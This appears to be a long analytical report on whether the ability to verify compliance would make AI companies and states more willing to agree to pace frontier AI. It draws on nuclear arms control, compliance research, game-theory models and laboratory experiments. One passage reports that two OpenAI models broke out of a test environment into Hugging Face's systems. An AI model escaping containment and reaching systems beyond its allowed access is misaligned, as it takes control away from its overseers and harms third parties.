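# Does Verification Capability Change Whether AI Developers Want to Cooperate?

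## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading artificial intelligence companies published a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The frontier is the handful of most capable AI models and the companies that make them. Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve without halting development.

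Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, though none of them was calling for a slowdown that week. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The signers say nobody takes that option now because "each company—and country" faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off holding back together, but each does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does.

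People who agree that a slowdown may become necessary disagree about whether having verification tools would change anyone's choices. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, a post from Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, presents such technology as what would let the two countries slow down "without having to naively trust one another." *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues nearly the opposite. It says that human inspectors with read-only access to a company's logs, code and messages could verify a slowdown today, and that what is missing is political will.

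Both sides cite nuclear arms control, but they disagree about the order of events. Amodo holds that verification technology made nuclear cooperation possible. According to AI Frontiers, the United States and the Soviet Union first recognized that they needed mutual disarmament, then sent inspectors into each other's bases to count warheads by hand. These are competing claims about cause and effect, and historical evidence can help assess them.

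### Who would be checking whom, and on what

Monitoring is collecting information about what another party is doing. Verification is using that information to judge whether the party is keeping a particular commitment. A satellite photograph of a new data centre is monitoring. It becomes verification only when it is used to check a commitment, and even then it can show whether the building exists but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving an old one to customers. Verification capability is the technical and institutional means of verifying, whether or not any agreement uses them. Two projects are already developing this capability for a deal that does not yet exist. Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of AI chips, and Lucid Computing, a startup, is running test racks that a government-funded team tries to defeat, with the failures published.

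The parties to such a deal would be the AI developers, meaning both the companies and the states behind them. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries." A company can promise only its own conduct, while a state can bind every company on its territory, even without a treaty. Nolan reports that in the weeks before the statement, US export controls took two Anthropic models out of use entirely, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of one of its own. The employees who signed the statement are neither companies nor states, and their published comments carry a note that they speak personally, although OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the same message.

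The possible agreements between developers vary just as much. The least demanding is a duty to warn others of incidents. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. A duty to warn would have been a small burden for OpenAI, but such a duty is hard to verify because an outsider has to show that a company kept quiet about something.

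Testing before release requires more. An outside evaluator has to see the model, and someone then has to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed. Amodo hopes its hardware can prove this, among other claims. Limits on training runs would cap the compute (the chips and processing) that goes into a new model, so a checker would have to know how many chips exist, who holds them, and what they are being used for. A speed limit on AI that improves AI would be the hardest to verify. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could audit the jobs using the most compute, cap how long AI agents work on their own, and monitor how much compute a company gives to the models it runs internally.

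*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a set capability level are created. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, objects that the word is vague and could cover many measures. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to the claim that "verification would help," which doesn't specify whom it would help or which promise it would help them keep.

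### Four meanings of "wanting to cooperate"

People who say that a company or a government wants to cooperate may mean a preference, a belief, a signature or a pattern of conduct. One often exists without the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

Willingness to agree is a preference for an agreement that everyone keeps over no agreement at all. Some parties lack it. They may expect to win the race or think the danger is exaggerated, and then even a perfect inspection system would not give them a reason to agree. This situation is called deadlock, meaning that at least one party prefers open competition to mutual restraint. Restraint here means limiting one's own AI development (or arms, or fish catch, or emissions) when others might not. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that two nuclear rivals must be open to a deal in principle before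 it makes sense to ask how to enforce one. He did not see that openness in Washington, Moscow or Beijing, for reasons that had little to do with inspection. Leaders did not feel the harm of having no agreement, and each had to worry that looking eager would lead the other side to demand concessions in a separate dispute, such as Ukraine.

Belief concerns what a party expects its rivals to do. A party can sincerely want mutual restraint and still race because it doubts that its rivals will hold back. This is an assurance problem, and it is where better verification would most obviously help.

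Parties sign agreements for many reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three: disarmament, stability, and advantage. An agreement made for advantage limits a rival's weapons while keeping one's own side ahead. Between the world wars, for example, the United States and Britain imposed a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength on Japan. A signature on such a treaty is poor evidence that any party preferred mutual restraint.

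Compliance means keeping an agreement after entering it. Defection, its opposite, means breaking an agreement or exploiting another party's restraint. Japan, for example, signed the naval limits and then cheated on them. Governments also sometimes behave as a treaty would require for years before they join it, or without ever joining.

By this standard, the July statement is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies face pressure not to slow down unilaterally in a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance problem, and a deadlock, so the signers' remark about competitive pressure doesn't show which of these the companies are in. Asking for the option to slow down also doesn't show how much someone would give up to use it. Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. That is at least a stated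 preference, though making a statement is much easier than slowing down.

Better verification capability raises the detection probability, the chance that somebody notices a violation early enough for others to respond. This should affect beliefs and compliance, but it is much less clear whether it makes anyone more willing to cooperate. A government that would rather race can say for years that a deal would be impossible to verify. Better verification removes that excuse, but the government may well still prefer to race, in which case the main effect will be to reveal which governments refuse a deal.

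### Why a good compliance record proves little

Checking whether parties kept agreements that had good monitoring does not show whether verification changed their willingness to cooperate. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explained why in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*

They were answering scholars whom they named the managerial school, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. The managerialists had found that states generally keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They held that lapses usually come from ambiguous wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or economic and social upheaval, and that the remedies are help, discussion and more transparency. Chayes and Chayes made about as strong a case for verification as anyone could, arguing that a high probability of discovery would deter deliberate cheating whether or not any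 sanction followed.

Downs and colleagues accepted the compliance record but disputed the inference drawn from it, using an example about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting the music budget did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a neighbouring district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that an orchestra short of practice will choose easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. This selection effect makes agreements look effective because parties tend to join agreements whose terms they would have followed anyway.

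To correct for it, the board member would need to know how hard the pieces were. The equivalent for treaties is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, or how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it. They show why depth matters with a small model in which two countries each start with tariffs of 100 percent and consider cutting them by the same amount. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so a deeper treaty needs longer punishment for cheating to sustain it. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but the general result is that shallow agreements need almost no enforcement. A record full of shallow agreements will therefore make enforcement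 look unnecessary.

Downs and colleagues thought much of the record of cooperation was shallow, meaning that states agreed to little more than they would have done anyway. The first US–Soviet agreement limiting offensive missiles, the interim agreement of 1972, froze land-based launchers roughly where each side's building programme had already taken them. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them. Three arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder to fit with this view, because they made deep cuts with no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues set these aside because the political system that supplied the baseline no longer existed. That seems a little hasty, since the Soviet Union signed all three before it dissolved. But if changed politics explains those treaties, that also counts against any explanation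 that mainly credits inspection.

From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. A new convention then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which are much easier to check than discharges in mid-ocean, and compliance became almost perfect. However, port authorities could now also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because easier checking and a heavier penalty arrived together, the case does not show how much either would have done alone.

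The 1922 naval treaty worked less well. American officials failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged them from responding to the ones they knew about. Downs and colleagues cite Fred Iklé's classic article "After Detection—What?" and conclude that transparency matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

They also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have inspired more cooperation and compliance than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. They stress enforcement anyway because policymakers know how to use it, and know much less about how to change what a government values.

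### Binding countries, or sorting them

Selection effects are hard to measure. In 2005, the political scientists Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein debated a good example, a clause in the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept Article VIII promise, among other things, to let residents exchange currency freely for ordinary international payments, such as those for imports. Simmons had reported in 2000 that countries that accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely than others to restrict such payments. She argued that the treaty itself kept governments from imposing restrictions, because accepting the article put their reputation with the markets at stake.

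von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, went back to the same data, covering up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. The raw gap is enormous. Signatories had restrictions in about 26 percent of their country-years and non-signatories in about 76 percent. But von Stein lined countries up by the number of years before and after they signed, and found that most of the change came early. Starting about four years before signature, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. In those last years before signing, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. The IMF's own practice helps explain this, since its staff first urged members to lift restrictions and generally raised the subject of signing afterwards.

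Some of a government's reasons for signing, such as a real conversion to liberal economic policy, appear in no dataset. To allow for them, von Stein estimated three linked equations: one for whether a country signs, one for whether a signatory imposes restrictions, and one for whether a non-signatory does. The method lets the unexplained part of the decision to sign correlate with the unexplained part of later behaviour. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, meaning that unmeasured factors that made a country likelier to sign also made it less likely to restrict. She then used the model to predict how an average non-signatory would behave with and without a signature. Signing made restrictions 13 points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, but the effect had virtually vanished from the second year. She concluded that the treaty mostly screens out governments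 with no intention of complying, because joining takes enough effort to deter them.

In the same issue of the journal, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. The governments that sign are the ones that mean to comply, since a promise made at random would be worthless. A government that improves its policy in order to sign may also be responding to the treaty, in which case the early improvement would be part of the treaty's effect.

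Their statistical complaints were sharper. One variable in von Stein's model marked the years after signing, so it predicted almost perfectly who was a signatory, and models of this type have no valid solution when that happens. They also reran her model without the correction for selection, and the estimated effect moved by only about four points. They argued that most of the drop from 27 to 13 came from other choices, chiefly how each model handled the passage of time.

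For their own estimate, they followed 66 countries from four years before signing to one year after. They tried to match each with a period in which another country had not signed but had the same history of restrictions and similar income, trade and reserves. They also tried to measure political will, which von Stein had treated as unobservable, using openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 countries. They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signature (95 percent interval from slightly below zero to 35.6) and by 24.2 points in the year after (3.9 to 43.1).

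Those intervals are wide, and matching can balance only measured variables. In one typical matched sample, about 66 percent of the future signatories still had restrictions the year before they signed, compared with von Stein's 31 percent for signatories in general. The matched countries are therefore mostly ones that had not reformed in advance, and the treaty may well have had a larger effect on them than on countries that already complied when they signed. Based on the two papers, selection is real and signing probably has some effect at first, but whether that effect lasts is an open question.

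Thirty years of records on more than a hundred countries could not settle the question, and AI has only a handful of frontier developers. The IMF case is also better evidence about commitment than about monitoring. The IMF held regular consultations with members that had not signed, and the data record restrictions for both signatories and non-signatories, so the groups differed in their commitments rather than in whether they were monitored. Learning whether the ability to check changes anything requires cases in which that ability varied.

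### Four tests

Nuclear weapons, fisheries, and ozone and climate policy offer such cases. None is an experiment, and all are subject to the selection effect. Four questions help to keep that effect in mind.

1. **Did monitoring improve before the agreement?** If the means of checking arrived afterwards, they cannot have produced it, unless the parties were counting on their arrival. The right order is weak evidence by itself, because governments also pay for monitoring when they already expect a deal. The date of signature can mislead too, as the four years of reform before Article VIII show.

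2. **Did behaviour change, or only reporting?** Better monitoring alters the figures even when nobody acts differently. Inspectors find more violations, or parties file more careful returns, or the violations move to wherever nobody is looking. The quantity to follow is the catch, the emissions, the warheads or the training runs.

3. **What else changed at the time?** With the oil tankers, checking became easier just as penalties grew heavier. Elsewhere the rival explanation might be a new leader, a cheap substitute for a banned product, or a bad scare.

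4. **What happened when monitoring stayed good but politics worsened?** This comes closest to an experiment, since the ability to check holds still while the willingness to agree moves. Von Stein's reading of Article VIII implies that a commitment has little hold once the conditions that led a state to sign have changed. Simmons and Hopkins expect a committed government to try harder than an uncommitted one under the same pressure. If restraint lasts through a bad period while inspectors can still see, that favours Simmons and Hopkins, and checking may be part of the reason. If it collapses in plain view, the ability to check was at most a necessary condition.

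## When does being able to check on a rival change the choice to cooperate?

The answer depends on what each party stands to gain or lose, and a few letters make that easier to follow. Suppose that two AI developers, which could be companies or states, each choose either to hold back or to race. From one party's side, the possible results are:

| Letter | Result |
|---|---|
| T | It races while its rival holds back |
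| R | Both hold back |
| P | Both race |
| S | It holds back while its rival races |
| D | It promises to hold back, races in secret, and its rival catches it |

Each letter stands for a number that sums up how good the result is for that party, counting profit, military position, the risk of disaster and anything else it cares about. Nobody knows the real numbers for AI, so the ones below are illustrations. They show which comparisons determine whether a party chooses to cooperate. Better verification affects only some of those comparisons.

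### Keeping a promise

A party that has signed an agreement and keeps it gets R. If it cheats, its rival notices in time with probability p (the detection probability), and the cheat gets D. Otherwise the cheat gets T. On average, cheating is therefore worth pD + (1 − p)T, and the party will comply if R is at least that large. Rearranging gives the compliance condition:

p ≥ (T − R)/(T − D)

If T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and D = 2, undetected cheating yields 4 more than complying, and getting caught yields 8 less than cheating undetected. So p must be at least 4/8, or 0.5, for complying to be at least as good as cheating. D equals P here because getting caught restarts the open race. If S is below 2, these are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

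Better monitoring changes this party's choice only if it moves p across the threshold. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 makes the promise worth keeping, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.95 does not affect the choice. Harsher penalties lower the threshold. If sanctions pushed D down to −6, a detection probability of 0.25 would be enough.

Here verification can make an agreement possible. When p is 0.3, each party can see that the other would cheat, so a sensible government may refuse to sign even though it would much prefer mutual restraint. Once p passes 0.5, it no longer has that reason to refuse.

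### Parties that would rather race

Now suppose that R = 3 and P = 4, with T and D still at 10 and 2. The compliance condition gives p ≥ 0.875. A very good inspectorate could hold signatories to this agreement, but neither side signs because both prefer the open race (4) to mutual restraint (3), a situation called deadlock. Signing requires R to be at least as large as P, and that condition does not depend on p.

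Even the 0.875 threshold makes inspection look more effective than it is, because it assumes that D is lower than P, so that a cheat who gets caught ends up worse off than if nobody had signed anything. The threat of a race doesn't deter a party that prefers racing. If getting caught only restarted the race, D would be 4 and the threshold would be 7/6, which no detection probability could reach.

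Arguments for verification often take willingness for granted. *If you can't trust then verify*, a technical proposal on the forum LessWrong, starts by asking the reader to imagine a powerful adversary who would also like to make a deal. That is a fair starting point for an engineer, but Weisiger doubted that the nuclear powers wanted a deal. A similar problem affects the claim in AI Frontiers that on-site inspectors who can question staff could make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. If so, p is already high for large training runs, and something other than poor detection must explain the lack of an agreement.

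Verification does affect willingness to sign in one way, through its cost. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading AI power and a follower, each of which must pay for monitoring. The pause can hold only if each country's gain from it at least covers the cost of monitoring its rival closely enough to make cheating unattractive. In Gan's worked example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out a voluntary agreement from the first month. Cheaper monitoring can therefore bring in a country that gains only a little from a pause, but not one that gains nothing.

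Deadlock can also end for reasons unrelated to inspection. If an accident convinced the party above that an open race was worth 2 rather than 4, it would want the agreement. An inspectorate able to catch seven cheats in eight would then matter, though it would have made no difference before the accident.

### Parties that are afraid of being alone

In the assurance problem, each party prefers mutual restraint to cheating. Suppose restraint by both is worth R = 6 to each party, racing ahead of a restrained rival T = 5, racing by both P = 2, and holding back alone S = 0. A party that was sure its rival would hold back would do the same without inspection. But a party that expects its rival to race will race too, because holding back alone gives the worst result.

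Let q be the probability a government assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth 6q on average and racing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q), so holding back is at least as good when q is 2/3 or more. A government that thought its rival had a 60 percent chance of holding back would still race, and so would a rival that reasoned the same way.

Suppose the government now gains a warning system that, half the time, reveals the rival's racing early enough for the government to join in. In those cases it gets P = 2 instead of 0, so S rises to 1 on average. The threshold for q falls to 1/2, and the government that was 60 percent confident now holds back. If the rival has the same warning system, racing alone also has a lower payoff, because the other side catches up half the time. T falls to 3.5 and the threshold to about 0.29. Each side also knows that the other now needs less confidence to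 hold back, which is a reason for both to raise q. If the warning always arrived in time, S would equal P and holding back would carry no risk.

Much therefore depends on whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance problem, and writers disagree. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a coefficient for how intense the rivalry is. A country that pauses for safety while its rival continues loses security immediately, whereas the danger from AI that pursues the wrong goals lies in the future, so both cut safety work to the minimum. But the security formula omits that danger, which is what would make mutual restraint worthwhile. If governments cared only about security and the coefficient were 1, two equal rivals would have zero security whether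 both raced or both paused, so neither would have a reason to sign an agreement.

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the same assumption makes racing dangerous for the racer. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and even if they kept control, it might concentrate enough power to end liberal democracy at home. If a state takes these risks into account, T (its payoff from racing while the rival cooperates) falls below R (its payoff when both cooperate). Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma, another name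 for the assurance problem, and conclude that states can avoid the race by setting up a verification regime.

The argument holds for states that believe in the dangers as firmly as in the advantage. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are rational and well informed, but governments can read the same evidence and weigh it differently. A leader who believes in the advantage but dismisses the dangers has a very high T, so a warning system is not enough for that leader.

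### When the choice comes round again

Rivals usually face this choice more than once. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party gives to next year compared with this year. It is lower if the party is impatient or the relationship may end. Suppose both sides hold back until someone notices a violation, after which both race permanently.

A party that keeps holding back gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats for one year, it gets T now. From next year on, with probability p, it gets P for ever; with probability 1 − p nobody has noticed, and things go on as before. It complies if

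R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[pP + (1 − p)R]/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

p ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P))

With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, a party that gives next year a weight (δ) of 0.9 will comply if the chance of detecting a violation (p) is at least 0.11. An inspectorate that misses eight violations out of nine is therefore enough, because a party that cheats risks losing many years of cooperation for one good year. At δ = 0.6, p must be at least 0.67, and below δ = 0.5 even an inspectorate that catches every violation is not enough. A government that expects to lose the next election, or a company that expects to run out of money, may give next year a weight that low.

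The size of the prize matters just as much. If T rises to 50 and δ stays at 0.9, the required detection probability is 1.22, which is impossible. With these numbers, even perfect detection can sustain cooperation only up to T = 42. A race with a decisive winner has this kind of large prize, which is the strongest theoretical reason to doubt that verification alone could hold an AI agreement together.

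The speed of detection can matter more than its certainty. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, measures monitoring by the detection lag, the time a cheat can gain before the other side notices and responds. In this report's notation, Fearon's condition is that the yearly discount rate times the lag must not exceed the logarithm of (T − P)/(T − R). At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, an agreement with T = 10 survives a lag of more than six years, but one with T = 50 survives only about ten months. With T = 50, a yearly inspection is therefore too slow even if it never fails, while one every six months would work if the race is still open when the result arrives. If a cheat could win outright in four months, the threat to resume racing in the sixth month would not deter cheating.

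Quick detection also reduces what a side can gain by defecting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which kind of AI agreement would least increase the first defector's chance of winning. Under an agreement that relies on verification, a side that detects the other's defection can resume racing at once. Although either side can leave suddenly, the defector then has little time to build a lead and less reason to try.

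In Gan's model, a country that secretly breaks out of a pause can reach the frozen frontier faster the longer the pause has lasted. The pause stops research on more capable models, but in Gan's example the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the beginning of the pause and 5.74 months two years later. In month 18.9, the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, and the monitoring needed to deter a breakout then costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring would move this point to month 31.8, and matched safety research, with each side verifying the other's, would move it to month 25.5.

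Gan took the inputs behind these dates from a scenario or assumed them, so the dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is more believable than the dates, and it complicates proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause for five years. If chips kept accumulating during the pause, inspectors who were good enough when the agreement was signed would have to keep getting faster or cheaper.

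### What the formulas take for granted

All of this assumes that the two parties know each other's payoffs and that those payoffs stay the same from year to year, though Gan's model already drops the second assumption. It also assumes that each government or company acts as one person, and that inspection costs nothing and reveals only whether the other side is complying. Finally, it assumes that the injured party always carries out its threat, although Downs and colleagues thought the interwar naval limits had failed in how parties reacted to violations.

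The formulas also assume that inspectors never accuse the innocent. If they falsely accuse a compliant party in one year out of ten, and every accusation ends the agreement for good, then with T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and δ = 0.9, the detection probability needed for compliance rises from 0.11 to 0.31. The average yearly payoff from the agreement also falls from 6 to about 4.1, because a false alarm will eventually end it. This lowers the gain from signing, so poor verification can deter a party that wants restraint and intends to keep its word.

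Under more general assumptions, Kandori (1992) proved in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that better information never removes an outcome the players could already sustain, and may add new ones. The proof uses the statistician David Blackwell's definition of "better", under which one signal is better than another if adding random noise to it could reproduce the other. This result is the best theoretical support for investing in verification, but it describes what patient players could sustain and doesn't predict what they will choose. If permanent mutual racing was possible before verification improved, it remains possible afterwards. The signals in Kandori's games also reveal only behaviour, whereas an inspector in a data centre may also learn things that help a rival, and in some models such information does harm.

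### Agreeing on the terms

Two parties can both prefer restraint and trust the inspectors, yet still fail to reach an agreement because each wants the terms that suit it best. Fearon argues that this happens in almost every field. States must first settle on a deal, and only then do they face the problem of catching cheats.

In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each favours a different one. They hold out until one gives in, and both are worse off without an agreement while they wait. Once they agree, they enter a repeated prisoner's dilemma like the one above. If they expect neither deal to be enforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously. They may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. If exactly one deal is enforceable, they have nothing to bargain over. If both are enforceable,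 each state has a reason to hold out for the deal it favours.

Caring about the future makes cheating less attractive, but it also gives each side more reason to hold out for the better deal, because that deal becomes worth more and another year of waiting matters less. In one of Fearon's examples, getting the favoured deal is worth about 20 percent more than getting the other, and both sides discount the future at 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the average wait for a deal is a year. Fearon's formula gives a wait of five years if the discount rate falls to 2 percent.

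Fearon draws part of his evidence from the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, where the main obstacle was a standoff over farm subsidies rather than the difficulty of detecting cheating. The United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way, and they let the legal deadline for American negotiators pass in 1990 and again in 1993. Fearon argues that each side bargained so hard because it expected to be bound by the result.

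A government that is holding out for better terms is easily mistaken for one that is deadlocked. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that American officials in the 1950s preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could conceivably get from the Soviet Union. Fearon reads the same record differently. He cites a 1955 memo in which the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up the race for ever and that America shouldn't give up this advantage for too little in return. On that reading, Dulles did want to end the race, but later and on better terms. A deadlocked government needs a reason to prefer restraint, while one that is holding out needs an offer it can accept or a reason to settle sooner. Better inspection provides none of these, and it may even give the parties more to argue about by making more of the possible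 deals enforceable.

An AI pause that froze today's capabilities would preserve the leader's advantage, while one that let the follower catch up first would eliminate it. Fearon also found that, between equally powerful states, lopsided deals are harder to enforce than even ones, because the party with the worse terms has more to gain by cheating. So the terms the leader would like best also need the most verification.

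### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested parts of this theory by paying students to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and varying what they can see. In these experiments mutual cooperation always pays more than mutual defection, and nobody negotiates the terms. The experiments can therefore show how monitoring affects people who can gain from cooperating, but they don't test deadlock.

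Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, recruited 240 undergraduates at Ohio State University. Each player earned 25 points a round if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the other player earned 15. After every round the computer ended the game with probability 0.1, which gives each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Players did not see each other's moves, only a number that averaged 20 if both had cooperated and 18 if one had defected, with random noise added. The standard deviation of the noise was zero, about 1.4, about 5.7 or about 14, depending on the group. Of two control groups, one got no signal, and the other saw everything but met a new partner every round.

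The table compares average payoffs with the highest payoffs that players could sustain according to the theory. On the scale used, 0 is constant mutual defection and 1 is constant mutual cooperation.

| What players could see | Theoretical maximum | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| The other's move, exactly | 1 | 0.845 |
| Low noise | 0.948 | 0.774 |
| Medium noise | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| High noise | 0 | 0.467 |
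| Exact moves, new partner every round | 0 | 0.418 |
| No signal | 0 | 0.270 |

Cooperation fell steadily as the noise grew, which theory predicts. Players did better than the theoretical maximum when the noise was high but fell short of it when the noise was low. In the last game of each session, 85 percent of players cooperated in the opening round in the three groups where cooperation was sustainable in theory, compared with 41 percent in the other groups.

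Average payoffs were almost the same in every group in the first game, but they diverged by about the third, as the players who could see each other's behaviour learned to cooperate and the others learned not to. Better monitoring helped people who could practise with several partners and start afresh each time. Frontier AI developers won't get several tries, so the first game's result may be more relevant to them.

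A later experiment found much less benefit from perfect information. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a working paper, compared three groups totalling 206 players, again with a one-in-ten chance of ending after each round. Players with perfect monitoring saw each other's moves. Under public monitoring, each player saw a signal about the other's move that was wrong one time in ten, and also saw the signal that the other player had received. Under private monitoring, a player saw only the signal about the other. In the last four games of each session, the share of cooperative moves was:

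| Monitoring | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 65% | 46% |
| Public, 10% errors | 73% | 58% |
| Private, 10% errors | 61% | 46% |

Over all rounds, players with shared but faulty information cooperated significantly more than players with perfect information. The private group did not differ significantly from either. The compliance formula suggests why accuracy helped so little. With these payoffs and a weight of 0.9 on the future, a detection probability of about 0.04 would be enough to make compliance worthwhile if there were no false alarms, and signals that were right nine times in ten were far above that. False alarms mattered more than missed violations. If players had punished forever after the first bad signal, public monitoring would have yielded only 37 percent of the gains from full cooperation.

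Players were more forgiving when a sign of defection could be wrong. A player who had just cooperated and then saw such a sign cooperated again 55 percent of the time under public monitoring, compared with 41 percent under perfect monitoring, where the sign was always accurate. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette concluded in the version published in 2019 that this leniency reduced the damage done by noise. Public monitoring also helped by letting each player see when the other had received a false alarm. A joint inspectorate that reports the same findings to both governments would resemble public monitoring, while two intelligence services that keep their findings to themselves would be closer to private monitoring.

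Reacting quickly to a rival doesn't make up for bad information about what the rival did. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had players choose how much to produce in a repeated market game with noisy prices, and varied how long they had to wait before changing their output. Reacting quickly normally helps players cooperate because a cheater profits for less time, but this benefit disappeared when the price was an unreliable guide to what the other player had done.

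Monitoring of any kind had little effect on some players. Aoyagi and colleagues estimated from players' moves that 19 percent of those under public monitoring, 27 percent under private monitoring and 31 percent under perfect monitoring defected in every round, even though mutual cooperation would have paid them more than twice as much as mutual defection.

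## Can better monitoring make an agreement harder to reach?

In the laboratory games, players learned from a signal only whether the other player had cooperated. An inspector in a weapons factory or a data centre learns much more, such as what else the site produces, how quickly, and how an enemy might disable it. If the agreement later collapses, the inspecting side keeps that knowledge. Even a government that intends to comply may therefore refuse inspections, and more thorough inspections give it more reason to refuse.

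The information that proves compliance with an arms agreement can also reveal secrets or weaknesses to a rival, a problem the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) call the transparency-security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They think fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why arms agreements are rare, explains too little. A state that wanted to prove its compliance could let the other side inspect it, and fear of cheating doesn't explain why states so often refuse.

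### How much a state can afford to show

In their model, one state could build new weapons and the other watches it. In each round, the watching state either takes a costly step (such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own) or offers to settle their disputes. The state that could arm decides whether to stay closed, which leaves its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or to open up by admitting inspectors or handing over records. If it accepts the offer, it decides whether to invest secretly in weapons. The investment may fail, but if it succeeds, the rival has to offer better terms from then on. Without an agreement, the state always invests, and the rival may respond with an arms race or a war. Arms races and wars waste resources, so in the model both sides always have something to gain from a deal.

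A viable deal must first make detection likely enough that secret arming isn't worthwhile. This transparency requirement is a version of the compliance condition in the previous section, and it gets stricter when a state can arm quickly or when cheating would greatly change the balance of power. For example, limiting a technically advanced state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to zero, because one hidden bomb matters less when the state already has a hundred. If spies and satellites already make detection likely enough, the two sides can sign a "closed" deal without inspections, and the trade-off doesn't arise.

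If monitoring from outside is not good enough, the monitored state has to let inspectors in, and the deal must also be safe for that state. Either side could then abandon the deal. The watching state could use what its inspectors have learned to attack or build up its forces, and the monitored state could expel the inspectors and start arming. Each side must get at least as much from the deal as from abandoning it, so what the two would get by abandoning it cannot add up to more than the total value of keeping the peace.

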